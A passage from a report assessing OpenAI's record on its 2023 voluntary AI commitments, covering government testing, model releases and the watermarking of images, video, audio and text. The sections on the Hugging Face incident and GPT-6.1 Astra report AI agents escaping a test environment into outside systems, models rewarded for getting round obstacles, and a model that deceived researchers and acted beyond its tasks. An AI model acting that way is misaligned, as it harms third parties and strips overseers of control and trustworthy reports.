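OpenAI has cooperated with the government more than the July commitments required. The second commitment asked companies only to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models directly.

In June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had already previewed the model's abilities, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. In a memo telling employees about the limited release, Altman wrote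 that OpenAI had made clear this was "not our preferred long term model".

This complies with the second commitment and with the outside testing promised in the first. It is weaker evidence that voluntary promises work, because a company has strong reasons to agree when the White House asks it directly. The administration had also just forced Anthropic to withdraw access to two of its models.

### The Hugging Face incident

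The most serious failure came the following month, during the kind of testing that OpenAI had promised to do. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents running on them broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The agents also got into other outside accounts and some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026.

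*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report OpenAI published in August. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alarm and decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

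In September the New York Times reported that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders months before the breach. According to the version in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to the article's opening as reproduced in Gary Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called for the company to replace its management.

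The newspaper also reported that independent researchers had found flaws that exposed employees' messages, OpenAI's source code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports. This bears on the fourth commitment, since paying people to report flaws achieves little if the company ignores their reports. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, adds that employees said Altman was not deeply involved in security. They said that Greg Brockman, who had represented OpenAI at the White House in July 2023, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most of the daily decisions.

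OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and acted promptly on flaws that researchers reported. He acknowledged it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out plans for better security and monitoring, and linked to a separate investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would help look for weaknesses in its systems.

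It is hard to say which promise the incident broke. The first commitment requires companies to test for hacking ability, and OpenAI was doing that. It doesn't require them to keep the models contained during the tests, which probably seemed unnecessary in 2023, when models could do little damage by themselves. And the red-teaming promise applies to major public releases, whereas OpenAI blamed the intrusion mainly on a research model it had kept for internal use.

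The third commitment, on securing the weights of unreleased models, fits the incident better. Sabin does not report that anyone took or leaked weights, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke this commitment. But OpenAI's own models had broken into its internal systems, which makes it hard to believe its security was adequate. If the employees' account is right, executives also had a specific warning and put the release date first. That is the clearest case of weak effort in OpenAI's record on the commitments.

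OpenAI did better at sharing information afterwards, as it had promised in the second commitment. It published a detailed technical report that included embarrassing findings about its own staff and training. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported similar failures, saying that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, so that companies would not be checking their own security. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits three years earlier.

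### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, counts in its favour. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but on 28 September, ten weeks after disclosing the breach, it confirmed that it would not release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

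OpenAI kept the first commitment in this case and went beyond it, since the July text didn't require it to hold the model back. The decision also counters the suspicion, common since the GPT-4o launch, that no test result would stop OpenAI from releasing a product on schedule. Holding the model back was a real sacrifice, because GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

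However, OpenAI made this decision when state attorneys general and Congress were already watching it closely, and it might have chosen differently under less scrutiny. It also set the safety standard itself and decided whether the model had met it. The reporting commitment applies only to models that a company releases, so OpenAI did not have to publish a system card showing how badly GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

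## Did OpenAI keep its promise to mark AI-made images, video and audio?

OpenAI has kept much of this promise, but slowly. It began attaching provenance data to its images in early 2024, but that data is easy to lose. The company didn't add a more durable watermark and a public checking tool until 2026. It did worse with video from its Sora model.

### What the promise requires

Under the fifth commitment, OpenAI was to develop "robust" mechanisms for marking audio and visual content, create a tool for recognising its own output, and work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared way of telling AI-made content from content made by people. According to the text OpenAI published, a mark should also identify the service or model, but need not identify the user.

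The commitment does not define "robust". Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide to the technology, suggests that a realistic aim is to make watermarks hard enough to evade that people can identify most AI-made content, while accepting that they will be of limited use when the stakes are high. By that standard, a mark should survive being screenshotted or posted online, which is mostly what ordinary people do with a picture or clip, but it needn't defeat a determined forger.

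### How the marks work and fail

OpenAI's provenance data follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and Microsoft. Software that follows the standard attaches a record to each file, showing which tool made it and what edits followed, and signs the record cryptographically to make it hard to fake or alter. But a screenshot copies the picture without the record, and a website may drop the record when someone uploads the file.

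SynthID, the Google DeepMind watermark that OpenAI now uses, changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. The pattern can survive a screenshot, though heavy cropping or compression may destroy it. It carries less information than C2PA data. OpenAI warns on its help pages that neither kind of mark shows how much of the content AI made, and that a file without a mark could still have come from OpenAI.

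### Images

According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company began adding C2PA data to all images from its DALL-E 3 model early that year. This included images made through its API, the interface that lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. In May 2024 OpenAI joined the C2PA steering committee and admitted that people could remove the data.

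OpenAI also announced a detector that examined the image itself, rather than any mark, to estimate how likely it was that DALL-E 3 had made it. In OpenAI's own tests, an early version recognised about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that were not AI-made. Compression and cropping made little difference. The detector was worse at telling AI models apart, and attributed 5–10% of images from other companies' models to DALL-E 3.

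Such a detector could have caught many of the images that had lost their C2PA data, but OpenAI at first offered it only to selected testers, such as research labs and journalism nonprofits. Sandhini Agarwal, who led OpenAI's work on trustworthy AI, told Sherwood News that the company wanted to understand the tool better before it was "let loose in the wild". One concern was that it might do badly on images from non-Western countries. That was a good reason to start with a trial, but the trial left out social platforms, which had the most use for a detector.

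OpenAI made a larger improvement two years later. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that in May 2026 the company began adding SynthID watermarks to images as well as C2PA data. OpenAI also opened a web page where anyone can upload an image and check for both. Some images made through the API still aren't covered, because OpenAI has exempted older models that it plans to retire soon.

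### Sora

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that makes realistic video with sound, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) said that all Sora videos had C2PA data and, at launch, a visible watermark. The company could trace clips back to Sora "with high accuracy", but only with internal search tools.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) promised these measures only for "first-party" products, meaning OpenAI's own website and app. The version for outside developers added neither the visible watermark nor C2PA data, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). "Pro" subscribers could also download some videos without the visible watermark, and others could remove it with online services. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) claimed visible watermarks only for "many outputs".

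Even in OpenAI's own products, the C2PA data was unreliable. In the forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user who tested videos downloaded from the Sora website reported finding C2PA data on a Pro download without the visible watermark, but not on videos with the watermark. A reporter for The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Sora's download button kept the data but that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" removed it. These were small, informal tests, and the Post did find C2PA data on the clip it made. Differences in subscription or date might explain the different results. Still, the tests make it hard to accept OpenAI's claim that every Sora video had the data, at least by the time the video reached a user's computer.

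ChatGPT was not much help to people who doubted a clip, either. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake Sora videos in tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard noted that OpenAI does not claim ChatGPT can recognise its own content, so these failures broke no promise. But many users would naturally ask ChatGPT whether a video is fake.

OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the developer version, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI's public checking tool opened three weeks after the app closed and supports images, audio files and PDFs but not video, so OpenAI never gave the public its own tool for checking a Sora clip. People could use the C2PA's free verification site, but only if the clip still had its C2PA metadata.

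### Do the marks survive on social media?

The Washington Post tested OpenAI's video marking in October 2025, using a single clip. Its reporters made the clip with Sora, confirmed that the file contained C2PA data naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the data, including platforms whose owners sit on the C2PA steering committee. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

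Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, said the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

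His criticism fits the platforms better than it fits OpenAI. Indicator counted the labels that users could see, but Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA standard, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read C2PA data without showing a label. The overall figures also combine three companies' tools. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's.

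But OpenAI shares the blame with the platforms. It knew in 2024 that its provenance data was easy to remove, and it was already using a watermark in Voice Engine, an experimental model for custom voices. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for provenance before any of these tests took place. The tests came before OpenAI added SynthID, so they do not show how well its current image watermarks survive.

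### Audio

OpenAI was slower to mark audio, although it had less to mark because the commitment exempted assistants' default voices. Voice Engine had a watermark by May 2024, but only a limited group could use the model. In July 2026 OpenAI added inaudible SynthID watermarks to audio from ChatGPT and the API, and extended its public checking tool to sound files. The tool works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds. OpenAI's help pages list no exception for ChatGPT's standard voices, so the company now seems to mark more audio than it promised to.

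### Why text is a separate case

OpenAI's commitment refers only to "audio or visual content", so the company did not break it by leaving text unmarked. Many people thought OpenAI had also promised to watermark text. On the day of the announcement, Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI, Google pledge to watermark AI content* (2023) reported that the pledge covered "all forms of content", including text, and the German broadcaster DW reported the same. The confusion probably came from the White House fact sheet, which said the companies would "ensure that users know when content is AI generated" without specifying which kinds of content.

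In June 2023 Altman said in a video with Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, that he "would love to show" OpenAI's work on watermarks "very soon", according to Dawn's *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations* (2023). The following month OpenAI withdrew a tool for recognising AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. That tool had judged text by its style rather than by a watermark.

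In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year (summarised in The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*). The company was divided over releasing them, partly because some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text.

OpenAI responded by updating its May 2024 page with different reasons. It said it had put images and audio first because they posed greater risks. Its text watermark was highly accurate and survived changes to parts of the text, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text or having another AI model reword it. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Even a low false-alarm rate would produce many wrong accusations across a huge volume of text.

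The worry about false accusations is serious, since a teacher might punish a student because of a detector's result. The argument about evasion is weaker, because OpenAI was already marking images with data that a screenshot would remove. OpenAI did not mention the risk of losing users in its statement, but that risk may have mattered as much as the reasons it gave.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark ChatGPT text in the EU because the AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by software. Elsewhere, it leaves the watermark off unless an API customer turns it on.

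The system, textGrain, changes how a model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model gives every possible token a probability and then picks one at random using those probabilities. textGrain creates several altered sets of probabilities that average out to the original ones, and a secret key determines which set the model uses at each step. For example, if two words are equally likely, one set might make the first word 70% likely and the other might make it 30% likely. Over many steps, a reader would see both words equally often. A detector with the key can identify which word was favoured at each step, and would find that the model chose it about 70% of the time instead of half the time.

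This is why the watermark needs long passages and some freedom of wording. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target of 1% false alarms, the detector identified about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. It was also much lower for mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to phrase an answer. OpenAI restricts the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, so a teacher or an editor still can't use it.

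### Were the marks "robust"?

OpenAI's marking of images fell short of the promise until May 2026. C2PA provenance data alone fails the modest test of surviving a screenshot or an upload, although the commitment let companies choose provenance data without a watermark. Now that OpenAI has added SynthID watermarks, its images probably meet the commitment.

Sora's marks never fulfilled the promise. The unmarked developer version is the clearest breach, because the commitment covers "any of their publicly available systems within scope", not just a company's own apps. OpenAI could argue that Sora 2 was out of scope, but it would have to explain why a model it called "state of the art" was not ahead of the industry.

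The audio marks are harder to fault, given the exemption and the watermarks OpenAI has since added. OpenAI released the checking tool to the public 34 months after the promise. This did not breach the commitment, which sets no deadline and does not clearly require public access, but for most of that time the commitment was of little use to the people it was meant to help.

OpenAI did best on shared standards. It helped run the C2PA, contributed to the EU's code on marking AI content, and adopted a competitor's watermark.
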